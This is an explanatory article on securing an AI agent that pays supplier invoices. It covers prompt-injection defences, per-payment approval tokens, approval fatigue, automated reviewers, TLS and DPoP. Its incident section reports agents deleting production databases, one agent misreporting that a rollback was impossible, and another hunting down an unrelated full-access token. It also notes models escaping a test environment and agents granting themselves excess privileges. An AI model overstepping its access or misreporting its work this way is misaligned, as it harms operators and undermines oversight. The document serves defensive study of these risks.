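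*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to computer-use agents. A planning model writes the whole plan, including its branches and loops, before any model sees a screenshot. A quarantined model then reads the screenshots and reports details such as whether a page has loaded or where a button is. The system can look for the same item in more than one way, and a separate verifier stops the run if it detects an attack.

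Text on a web page therefore cannot add new steps to the plan. It may still mislead the quarantined model about what is on the screen, which could make the agent follow the wrong branch of the plan or click the wrong button. The plan also has to cover what the screen might show, which is hard to predict on an unfamiliar website.

For payments, the firm can avoid much of the problem by giving the agent a payment tool instead of a browser. If the bank offers only a website, each click that submits a payment still sends a request containing an account number and an amount. The bank can check that request against the supplier list and the daily limit without interpreting the click.

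## Temporary privileges, approval and recovery for high-impact actions

A checking component can allow a tool call, refuse it or hold it until a person decides. If it held every call, the firm would save little by using an agent, so someone has to choose which actions a person reviews. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval.

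A firm can measure an action's impact and reversibility together as the harm that would remain after it had done everything it could to undo the action. An action is high-impact if that harm is more than the firm is willing to accept without a person reviewing the action first. The severity scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is similar. It runs from 0, for a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, through 7, for deleting rows from a live database, to 10, for harm such as leaking a company's entire source code. Likelihood is a less useful measure for an agent that reads text from outsiders, because an attacker can deliberately cause an action that would otherwise be rare.

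| Action of the invoice agent | Harm it can do | Undoing it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Planted text reaches the model | Discard the agent's context | Standing permission |
| Look up a purchase order | A supplier's prices may leak | Impossible once they have left the firm | Standing permission, one order at a time |
| Pay a known supplier up to 10,000 euros | Up to 10,000 euros | An honest supplier returns the money | Standing permission, within the daily limit |
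| Pay more than 10,000 euros | Up to the account balance | The same, with more at stake | Permission for one payment, after a person approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment to that supplier | The entry is easy to correct, but money already sent may be gone | No permission |

Changing a supplier's bank details can redirect every later payment, even though it edits only one field and moves no money itself. The agent may tell a person that a supplier has asked for a change. That person should then call the supplier on a number the firm already had, and make the change from their own account.

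### Just-in-time access

Just-in-time access grants a privilege when an action needs it and withdraws it straight afterwards. Suppose the firm buys a packaging machine and receives an invoice for 38,000 euros, its first above 10,000. The firm could raise the agent's limit for this payment only. If it raised the limit permanently, every later mistake or attack could involve larger payments.

1. **Request.** The agent's software asks the authorisation server for permission to pay this invoice, giving the account number, amount and reference.
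2. **Reason.** The server fetches the purchase order and delivery record from the firm's own systems instead of relying on an explanation from the agent.
3. **Decision.** Fixed rules reject any payee who is not on the supplier list. If the request passes, the finance director, Jonas Weber, approves or rejects it on a device the agent cannot reach.
4. **Token.** The server issues a token that permits this one payment.
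5. **Expiry.** The token stops working once the bank has accepted the payment, or after ten minutes if nobody has used it.
6. **Record.** The server logs the request, the evidence, Weber's decision and the bank's reply in a place where the agent cannot write.

If Weber doesn't answer, the request lapses and the invoice waits.

With three such invoices a year, the extra privilege exists for at most 30 minutes a year, whereas a permanently higher limit would be available all year. The difference matters most when a thief has copied the agent's ordinary credential, because there is usually no extra privilege for the thief to use. A redirected agent can request access at any time, so protection in that case depends on Weber's decision. If the server approved every request automatically, just-in-time access would add little more than a log entry.

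### Tying the approval to the exact payment

In a careless version of this design, Weber approves "the machine payment" and the agent gets ten minutes in which it may pay up to 50,000 euros to anyone. If the next invoice contains a planted instruction, the agent can spend Weber's approval on the attacker's account. To prevent this, the server writes the approved details into the token:

```
{
  "sub": "invoice-agent",
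  "approved_by": "jonas.weber",
  "action": "make_payment",
  "payee_account": "machine supplier's account number",
  "amount_eur": 38000,
  "reference": "invoice 2307",
  "jti": "approval-0093",
  "exp": 1796123400
}
```

The server signs the token, so any alteration makes the signature invalid. The bank compares the payment order with the token's fields and refuses the order if the account number or amount differs. It also stores the identifier in `jti` and accepts it only once, so the agent can't send the same approved payment twice.

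Weber's screen has to show the values that go into the token. If it shows a summary that the agent wrote, an attacker who controls the summary can get Weber to approve a different payment. Similarly, European payment rules already require that the code confirming an online payment be valid only for one amount and one payee.

Approval of a coding agent's command has to cover more than the command's exact text. If a person approves "Run the clean-up script", the agent could still edit the script before running it, so the approval has to cover the script's contents too. It also has to name the resources the command will affect, because the same command can delete a test database one day and a live one the next.

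### Separation of duties

Weber's approval adds protection only because the agent cannot give it. Under separation of duties, one identity prepares an action and another releases it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this in 1975, comparing it to a lock that needs two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. When the agent is acting for Marta Klein, who started the day's run, her approval would not separate the duties, because both the preparation and the release of the payment would be under her name.

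The division fails if the agent can change its own privileges. An agent that may edit the policy file, add itself to a group or create a second account can use that access to give itself the power to release its own payments. ASD's ACSC and its partners would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, and from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Agents can exceed their authority even when no attacker is involved. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it.

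For moderate stakes, the agencies recommend approval by several agents, and for high stakes they add a person. Several agents give less protection than their number suggests if they run on the same model. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share p of bad payments, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. At a correlation of 0.8, both miss 8.2%, which is only slightly better than one reviewer. These numbers are illustrative, but there is good reason to expect a high correlation between two copies of a model. They learned from the same data, tend to misread the same invoice in the same way, and may both follow the same planted instruction.

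The second reviewer is more useful if it works from different information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that receives the user's messages and the coding agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. An instruction planted in a file therefore doesn't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent's explanations can't persuade it. In Anthropic's tests, giving the reviewer the withheld information made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. For the invoice agent, the ordinary software that looks up the account number is better than a reviewing model.

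### How carefully people review requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for its user's approval before each command or file change. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and put the figure at 97% in August 2026. Most of the requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users objected much more often when asked to approve a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39% of them.

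Anthropic tested how often people miss dangerous permission requests. The 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment and did not know what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have already approved so many.

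The testers were not risking their own code, so a developer working on a live system may well catch more. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it supported the company's decision to replace approval requests with automated review. But even a reviewer who caught three times as many as the testers did would miss most of them.

In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

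### Fewer requests, automated review and fixed limits

One option is to ask for approval less often and for larger units of work, such as a plan. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them, although users may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because they noticed a danger. Approving a plan also constrains the agent less than issuing a token for one payment, because the agent can depart from the plan.

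Anthropic's auto mode uses a model to do most of the reviewing. Routine actions such as reading files go ahead, and riskier ones go to the model for review. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to go back to asking the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands from the experiment, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had caught.

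It did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not consented to the agent overwriting the project's history.

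The reviewer's quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of those actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, or 850 in a test of 10,000. Adding a second stage that reasons about each flagged action reduced the number of harmless actions blocked to about 40 but raised the miss rate.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is compatible with the experiment only if people read a rare and important request more carefully than the testers read theirs. This is plausible,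 but the experiment did not measure it.

The remaining option is to remove the dangerous operation so that nobody has to judge it. Prisma makes software that developers use to read databases and change their structure. Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that version 8 has no command for resetting a database and verifies every step of a structural change. Someone determined to empty a database can still do it with other tools, but an agent is less likely to do it while trying to fix something else. A fixed limit like this works as well on the five-hundredth request as on the first. For the invoice agent, fixed limits would cover the 400 ordinary invoices, leaving a handful of requests a year that Weber has time to read.

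### Agents that damaged production systems

In several documented cases since mid-2025, an agent with valid access deleted or disrupted a production system, meaning one that real customers or users depend on. None of the cases below involved an attacker.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything. It could do this because it had write access to the production database while working on development. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data, so the earlier versions had survived. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never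 be possible. Replit began separating development from production databases automatically, which removes that access, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes to a system that customers use to examine their costs. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* reports that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said the agent had its operator's permissions and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon disputes this account. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon mentions lost data, so backups do not seem to have been an issue.

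Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role, which it calls user error, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the event affected one service in one of 39 regions. Both sides describe an operator with too much access. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, restores the separation of duties the engineers had lacked. The sides disagree more about a second incident, which employees linked to another Amazon coding tool. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false".

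A similar argument followed outages of Amazon's online shop in March 2026. According to press reports summarised in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but the reference was removed before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

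*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes the best-documented deletion. Grigorev runs the course platform DataTalks.Club and blames himself for what happened. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file listing what it manages. To save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month, he put a new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against Claude's advice. He had also changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform started building everything again. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

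Grigorev told the agent to delete the duplicates. He then gave it an archive from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real platform. The agent then ran `terraform destroy`, which made sense for removing duplicates but deleted the live platform, including its database, two and a half years of coursework and the automatic snapshots. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev had let the command run. He needed to see the list of resources it would destroy, because the text of the command did not show them.

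In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a credential didn't work, the agent searched for another and found a token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it allowed every operation at Railway, the company hosting the database. With it, the agent took nine seconds to delete the storage volume that held the live data and its backups. PocketOS's newest other copy was three months old.

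Crane blames Railway for offering only tokens with full access. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Both seem partly right. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, project or environment, and a token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But apart from logins for third-party applications, he describes none limited to an operation such as managing domains. They also disagree about backups. Railway kept separate disaster-recovery copies off-site, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full.

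The evidence for two later cases is weaker. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026. The developer had given it unlimited rights, and backups saved only part of the data. In October, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*, an agent with access to a production company's server deleted an edited season, which could not be restored from any copy. That account comes from a Swedish newspaper's unnamed sources, and the producers mention only a "technical breakdown".

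These cases cannot show how often agents cause such damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security products, and calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the tasks that went well. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

### Backups and delays outside the agent's reach

Grigorev and Crane both had backups, but in each case one operation deleted the data and the backups they could see. They got their data back because the hosting company held a copy that the customer's credentials could not delete. A firm can arrange the same protection by keeping backups under a separate account, where the agent's identity can add backups but not alter or delete them.

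The interval between backups determines how much recent work can be lost, which is up to 24 hours' worth with nightly copies. The firm must also keep each copy for longer than it takes to notice a problem. If an agent corrupts the supplier records and nobody notices for ten days, seven daily copies will all contain the error. Restoring a backup also takes time, and the system may be down until it finishes.

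A firm also needs to know that its backups work. Grigorev now has a program that builds a new database from the latest backup every night, runs a simple query on it and keeps it ready as a replacement. He also turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS. An agent with enough privilege could turn this protection off, so it prevents accidents better than it prevents attacks.

Delaying a deletion often takes less work than restoring from a backup. Railway's website already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but its API, which the agent used, deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. The delay helps only if someone notices the pending deletion within 48 hours and the agent cannot shorten the delay.

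Payments require a different safeguard, because a backup cannot reverse them. The firm can have the bank hold the agent's payment orders until the next morning, so that someone can check them against the purchase records and cancel any that are wrong. If the reviewer catches every wrong order, the firm loses none of the 50,000 euros that the daily limit lets the agent pay out. Suppliers wait a day longer for their money, which is acceptable for most invoices.

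### Whether to use agents for critical tasks

ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet they note at the start of the same guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". They also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, though an organisation that followed the restriction would rarely need them. The agencies are most likely advising caution until standards and tests mature, while helping organisations that use agents for riskier tasks anyway.

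In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent of one of those agencies, advised a more gradual approach, in which organisations begin with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy and privileges as their confidence and safeguards improve. The advice came after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and gained access to the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The directorate still expects agents to become a powerful aid to network defenders.

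Companies already use agents for more than low-risk work. Amazon's engineers let an agent change a live AWS service. Adobe uses Claude Code in auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, though engineers review the finished changes. The case for going further is that people also delete databases, and that the human reviewers in Anthropic's experiment performed much worse than the automated one. But an agent can complete in nine seconds an action that a person would have had several chances to reconsider, and nobody has published a failure rate for agents on critical systems.

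Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge risk by the task or by the agent's access. Paying suppliers is sensitive work, but an agent that does it under a daily limit, with each payment order held overnight, poses less risk than an agent that tidies files on a server where it can delete everything. The gradual approach makes more sense where limits and delays can reduce the possible loss to an amount the firm can bear, as with supplier payments, than where a single permitted action can cause irreversible harm.

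### Industrial control systems

Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. For AI in these settings, the Five Eyes guidance refers readers to a separate document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and ASD's ACSC published with partner agencies in December 2025. It has four principles:

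- Understand the risks that AI brings to these systems, and train staff in them.
- Establish that there is a good reason to use AI for the particular job, including how it will handle plant data and what role the vendor will have.
- Set up governance, and keep testing the models.
- Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely, and include AI in plans for responding to incidents.

The agencies advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in such plants, and they hold people responsible for safety. For example, an agent at a water works could read sensor data and suggest a new chlorine dose. An operator would decide whether to apply it, and a separate controller would block any dose outside fixed bounds. The approval and the limits work as they do for a payment, but recovery differs because the operator can restore the previous setting in seconds but cannot take back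 water that has already reached people's homes.

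## How encryption stops an attacker between the agent and a service

Weber's approval token is signed, so it becomes invalid if anyone alters the machine supplier's account number on its way to the bank. Most of the agent's messages are not signed. The invoice text sent to the model, the tool call the model returns and the ordinary payment orders all depend on the connection to keep them secret and intact.

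### The agent's connections

| Connection from the firm's software | What reading it gives an attacker | What changing it lets an attacker do |
|---|---|---|
| To the model provider | Invoices, supplier prices and the key for the firm's model account | Rewrite an invoice before the model reads it, or replace the tool call that comes back |
| To the authorisation server | Tokens, as the server issues them | Send the software to a false server that collects its credentials |
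| To the bank and other tools | Payment orders, balances and the tokens sent with them | Change a payee, or confirm a payment that the bank never made |
| To other agents | The tasks and results they exchange | Assign a false task or return a false result |

A connection that carries no secrets still needs protection. Suppose the agent looks up exchange rates on a public website. An attacker who can change the reply can add an instruction to it, which the model will read along with the rates. The attacker might be on the same Wi-Fi network, control a router along the way, or give the firm's computer a false address for the website.

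### Why encryption without authentication fails

A Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two parties that have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. Both start from two public numbers, here p = 23 and g = 5. "Mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23.

1. The firm's software picks the secret number 6 and sends the bank 5⁶ mod 23 = 8.
2. The bank picks the secret number 15 and sends back 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19.
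3. The firm's software computes 19⁶ mod 23 = 2, and the bank computes 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2. Both now have the key 2.

The results match because each side has raised 5 to the power 6 × 15. Someone who only listens sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, and has to work out which power of 5 gives 8. With numbers this small, that takes at most 22 attempts. Real connections mostly use an elliptic-curve version of this exchange, and the best published attack on a typical 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

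An attacker who can change messages doesn't need to solve that problem. They pick their own secret number, 13, compute 5¹³ mod 23 = 21, and send 21 to both sides in place of the real values.

| | Secret | Value received | Resulting key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's software | 6 | 21 | 21⁶ mod 23 = 18 |
| Bank | 15 | 21 | 21¹⁵ mod 23 = 7 |
| Attacker, with the firm | 13 | 8 | 8¹³ mod 23 = 18 |
| Attacker, with the bank | 13 | 19 | 19¹³ mod 23 = 7 |

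The attacker decrypts each payment order with key 18, changes the account number, encrypts the order again with key 7 and sends it on. Both connections use working encryption, and neither end reports an error. Larger numbers wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to find anyone's secret. The firm's software needs evidence that the value it received came from the bank.

### The TLS 1.3 handshake

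TLS supplies that evidence with a certificate and a signature. A certificate links a name, such as the bank's web address, to a public key, and a certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the name. Operating systems and programs come with a list of authorities they trust. The current version of the protocol, TLS 1.3, opens a connection as follows, with the small numbers standing in for the real ones:

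1. The firm's software sends a `ClientHello`, which lists the methods it supports and contains its Diffie-Hellman value, 8.
2. The bank replies with a `ServerHello`, which names the chosen method and contains the bank's value, 19. Both sides compute the shared key and encrypt the rest of the handshake.
3. The bank sends its certificate.
4. The bank sends a `CertificateVerify` message. This is a signature, made with the private key that belongs to the certificate, over a digest of every handshake message so far. It therefore covers both Diffie-Hellman values.
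5. The bank sends a `Finished` message, a check value that it computes from the same messages and the shared key.
6. The firm's software checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate, that the certificate is in date and names the bank, and that the signature and check value match its own record of the messages. It then sends its own `Finished` message, followed by the payment order.

If the attacker substitutes 21 as before, the two sides end up with different records.

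| | Value from the firm | Value from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's record | 8 | 21 |
| Bank's record | 21 | 19 |

The bank signs a record that contains 21 and 19. If the attacker forwards that signature, the firm's software checks it against a record containing 8 and 21, and the check fails. The attacker can't produce a matching signature without the bank's private key.

The `CertificateVerify` signature exposes the substitution. The certificate alone would not expose it, because the certificate is public and the attacker can copy it. Neither would `Finished`, because the attacker shares a key with each side and can compute a correct check value for both.

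### Mutual TLS

In an ordinary TLS connection only the bank proves its identity, and it learns who is calling when a token arrives inside the encrypted connection. Mutual TLS adds proof from the caller to the handshake:

1. The bank includes a `CertificateRequest` among its own handshake messages.
2. After checking the bank's certificate and signature, the agent's software sends its own certificate. This can be the one-hour certificate that SPIRE issues.
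3. The software signs its record of the handshake with the matching private key and sends the signature.
4. The bank checks the certificate's authority, its expiry date and the signature. It then looks up the name `finance/invoice-agent` and finds the account it belongs to.

This also limits the damage if the firm is careless, for example if a developer switches off the check of the bank's certificate. An attacker can then pose as the bank, read the payment order and return a false confirmation. But they can't open a connection to the bank as the agent, because the record the agent signed contains the wrong values for that connection.

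ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend mutual TLS for every call between agents and from an agent to a service. They also recommend that services refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted registry. The drawback of mutual TLS is that the organisations at both ends have to issue, renew and recognise certificates. Large services often end the TLS connection at a front-end server, which passes the caller's name to the inner systems as plain text. An attacker who can reach an inner system directly could forge the name, so those systems should accept connections only from the front end.

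### Whether mutual TLS ensures non-repudiation

Mutual TLS does not provide non-repudiation for the messages themselves, although the agencies recommend it "to ensure non-repudiation". Non-repudiation means a sender cannot credibly deny having sent a message, because a third party such as a court can check the proof.

Suppose the bank's log contains an order for 9,800 euros and the firm denies sending it. If the bank kept the handshake, the agent's signature in it is good evidence that someone holding the agent's key connected to the bank. But the signature doesn't cover the payment order, which was sent after the handshake. TLS protects the order with keys that both ends hold, so the bank could have written the order itself and encrypted it in the same way. A court would have to take the bank's word that it didn't.

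The agencies' advice is still sound if they mean that a service can reliably attribute calls in its own logs. To give an outsider proof, the agent's software has to sign the order itself. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024, specifies how to sign chosen parts of a web request, including a digest of its contents. The bank then stores the order with its signature, the agent's certificate and a timestamp from a party both sides trust. The timestamp matters because a one-hour certificate will have expired before any dispute.

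Even a signed order proves only that someone used the agent's key, not that the firm wanted the payment.

### Tying a token to a key

The tokens described so far are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. The bank can also require the caller to prove that it holds a private key, which the agent's software never sends to anyone. Then a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

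One way is to tie the token to the certificate that the agent uses for mutual TLS. The authorisation server writes a fingerprint of that certificate into the token, and the bank accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate. SPIRE replaces the agent's certificate about every half hour, so the software has to request a new token whenever it switches to a new certificate.

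Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) does the same job without mutual TLS. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out these steps:

1. The agent's software creates a key pair and signs a short proof with the private key. It sends the proof, which includes the public key, with its token request.
2. The authorisation server ties the token to that public key.
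3. For every request to the bank, the software signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
4. The bank checks the signature and confirms that the key in the proof is the one the token names. It also checks that the proof is recent and belongs to this token and this kind of request.

The signed contents of a proof for a payment might look like this:

```
{
  "jti": "a new random identifier",
  "htm": "POST",
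  "htu": "address of the bank's payment service",
  "iat": 1796119260,
  "ath": "digest of the token"
}
```

The `htm` field gives the type of web request, and `htu` gives the address it goes to. As with Weber's approval token, the bank can refuse a `jti` it has already seen.

The proof doesn't cover the payee or the amount. Fett and colleagues rely on TLS to protect the message's integrity and require DPoP to use HTTPS, which is web traffic inside TLS. Without that protection, someone who intercepted a token with an unused proof could send a different payment order to the same address while the proof was still fresh. Because the proof leaves out the payment details, DPoP also does not provide non-repudiation for payments.

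An attacker who controls the agent's software for a few minutes could also sign proofs with future dates and save them to use later. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain an unpredictable value that the service chose recently.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The current specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026, makes its authorisation rules optional, so a tool server with no login can still comply. An agent that starts a tool as a program on its own machine takes the credentials from that machine's settings instead.

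For servers on a network that do use authorisation, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) contain these main rules:

- The authorisation server must use HTTPS for all its addresses. After a login, it may send the user only to an HTTPS address or back to the user's own machine.
- The agent's software must state which tool server it wants a token for, and a tool server must reject any token that an authorisation server issued for a different one.
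- A tool server that calls another service must obtain a separate token for that service. It must not pass on the one it received.
- The token must travel in a header of every request and never in the web address, which often ends up in logs.
- If the authorisation server's reply states who sent it, the software must compare that with the server it meant to use. This stops a malicious authorisation server from collecting login codes that an honest one issued.

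The rules on separate tokens, like the `aud` field in Klein's token, stop a malicious currency converter from using the agent's token at the purchase system.

The Model Context Protocol specification still requires bearer tokens and does not yet tie them to keys. The protocol's August 2026 roadmap includes work to finish a DPoP specification and get it adopted. According to the roadmap, authorisation also still assumes that a person will approve access in a browser, which doesn't suit an agent running alone on a server. Existing tool servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens, according to the protocol's more detailed plan.

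The July revision also removed protocol sessions, in which a server could recognise a series of requests by an identifier. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to remember something between calls gives the agent a reference, which the agent passes back as an ordinary tool input. An attacker can no longer steal a session identifier, but these references are visible to the model, and a planted instruction might get it to reveal one. Servers should therefore check the token on every call and confirm that the reference belongs to the caller.

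Some gateways inspect tool calls on their way to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) has the agent's software copy the tool's name into a header, so a gateway can read it without opening the message body. A server that processes the body must reject the request if the name there differs from the one in the header. Otherwise an attacker could get a payment past the gateway by putting `get_weather` in the header and `make_payment` in the body.

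### How the protection fails in practice

Developers sometimes switch off certificate checks to get past an error on a test system, then leave them off when the program goes into use. The program still encrypts its connections, so nobody notices that it accepts a certificate from anyone. A program can also check that a trusted authority signed the certificate but not whose name is on it, which lets an attacker use a valid certificate for their own website. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev et al., 2012) reports faulty checks in several programs, including software that Amazon and PayPal gave merchants for handling payments. An agent that can edit code might also switch off the checks to make an error go away.

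Checking a certificate correctly doesn't help if a trusted authority has signed a false one. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used a false certificate for Google to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Public logs of new certificates now make false ones easier to discover, though usually only after they are issued. For connections between its own systems, the firm can set those systems to trust only its own authority, so that a break-in at another authority doesn't affect them.

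An attacker could also try to replay a payment order by recording it and sending it again. TLS prevents this within a connection by numbering the messages. But TLS 1.3 has an optional mode that lets a returning client send data in its first message, before the server has contributed anything new. An attacker can replay that message, so the bank shouldn't accept payments in this mode.

An attacker who can't read or change messages can still block them. If they block the bank's confirmation, the agent may assume the payment failed and send it again over a new connection. TLS doesn't stop the second order, because the agent did send it. The firm's software should give each payment a unique identifier and reuse it for every retry, so the bank can recognise the duplicate.

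TLS protects a message only as far as the other end of the connection. If the firm uses an API router to reach its model provider, the connection ends at the router, which can read and change every message sent through it.

### Flaws in agent software

Many developers run tool servers on their own computers and leave out encryption and login, on the assumption that nothing outside the machine can connect. A web page can get around this through the developer's browser, in an attack called DNS rebinding:

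1. The developer opens a page on the attacker's website.
2. The attacker changes the website's entry in the internet's address system so that its name now points to the developer's own machine.
3. The page sends a request to its own website. The browser allows this, but the new entry directs the request to the local tool server.
4. The tool server carries out the request, and the page can read the reply.

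The request still carries the name of the attacker's website in its `Origin` header, so MCP requires servers to check this header and refuse requests from names they don't recognise. It also recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same machine. This restriction alone wouldn't stop DNS rebinding, because the browser is on the same machine.

Some software has lacked this check. Vulners' *CVE-2026-11624* lists an MCP product that gave users no way to check the host a request came from until version 0.25.0 added a list of allowed hosts. A more serious flaw, CVE-2025-49596, affected MCP Inspector, Anthropic's program for testing tool servers. Before version 0.14.1, the program required no login between its two parts, and a malicious web page could use it to run commands on the developer's computer.

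In July 2025, the security company JFrog reported a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents on a desktop to remote tool servers. The program received a login address from the server and opened it without proper checks, so a malicious server could send a specially written address that ran commands on the user's computer. If the connection used plain HTTP, an attacker on the local network could do the same by altering a legitimate server's reply. HTTPS would have stopped the attacker on the network but not the malicious server, so the program also needed a fix, which came in version 0.1.16.

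These reports describe what an attacker could do but don't include victim counts. In each case, the encryption was sound, but a program that made or accepted connections had a weakness.

### What traffic size and timing reveal

TLS hides the content of messages, but someone watching the network can still see which servers the agent contacts, when, and roughly how much data it exchanges. An observer who sees the invoice agent contact the model provider and then the bank can infer that it has probably made a payment.

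Traffic from a language model can reveal more, because many services send the answer a few words at a time. Each piece travels in its own encrypted message, whose length depends on the length of the text. In November 2025, McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft showed in *Whisper Leak* that the size and timing of these messages can reveal the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers on the size and timing of the encrypted replies without decrypting them.

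The classifiers separated the two groups almost perfectly for many of the models. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an observer would do with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For many models, the observer could find 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations without a false alarm. That estimate is uncertain, because 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to rule out one false alarm in every few thousand conversations. Even that many false alarms would outnumber the correct identifications at 10,000 to one. The observer also has to choose the topic beforehand and collect training data from the same model.

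McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random padding, sending several words together and inserting dummy messages. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. After they reported the problem, OpenAI added a field of random text of varying length to its streamed replies. Microsoft did the same in its Azure cloud service, and Mistral added a similar field. Microsoft said Azure's change reduced the attack to a level it no longer considered a practical risk.

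The invoice agent does not need to show words as the model generates them, so the firm can ask the provider to send each answer in one piece. An observer then sees only the answer's total length and how long the model took.

### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

Both the key exchange and the signatures in TLS depend on mathematical problems that attackers cannot solve in practice. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered that some of the encryption and signature methods used online are weaker than people thought. The flaws are mathematical, so better-written software that uses the same algorithms would still have them. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

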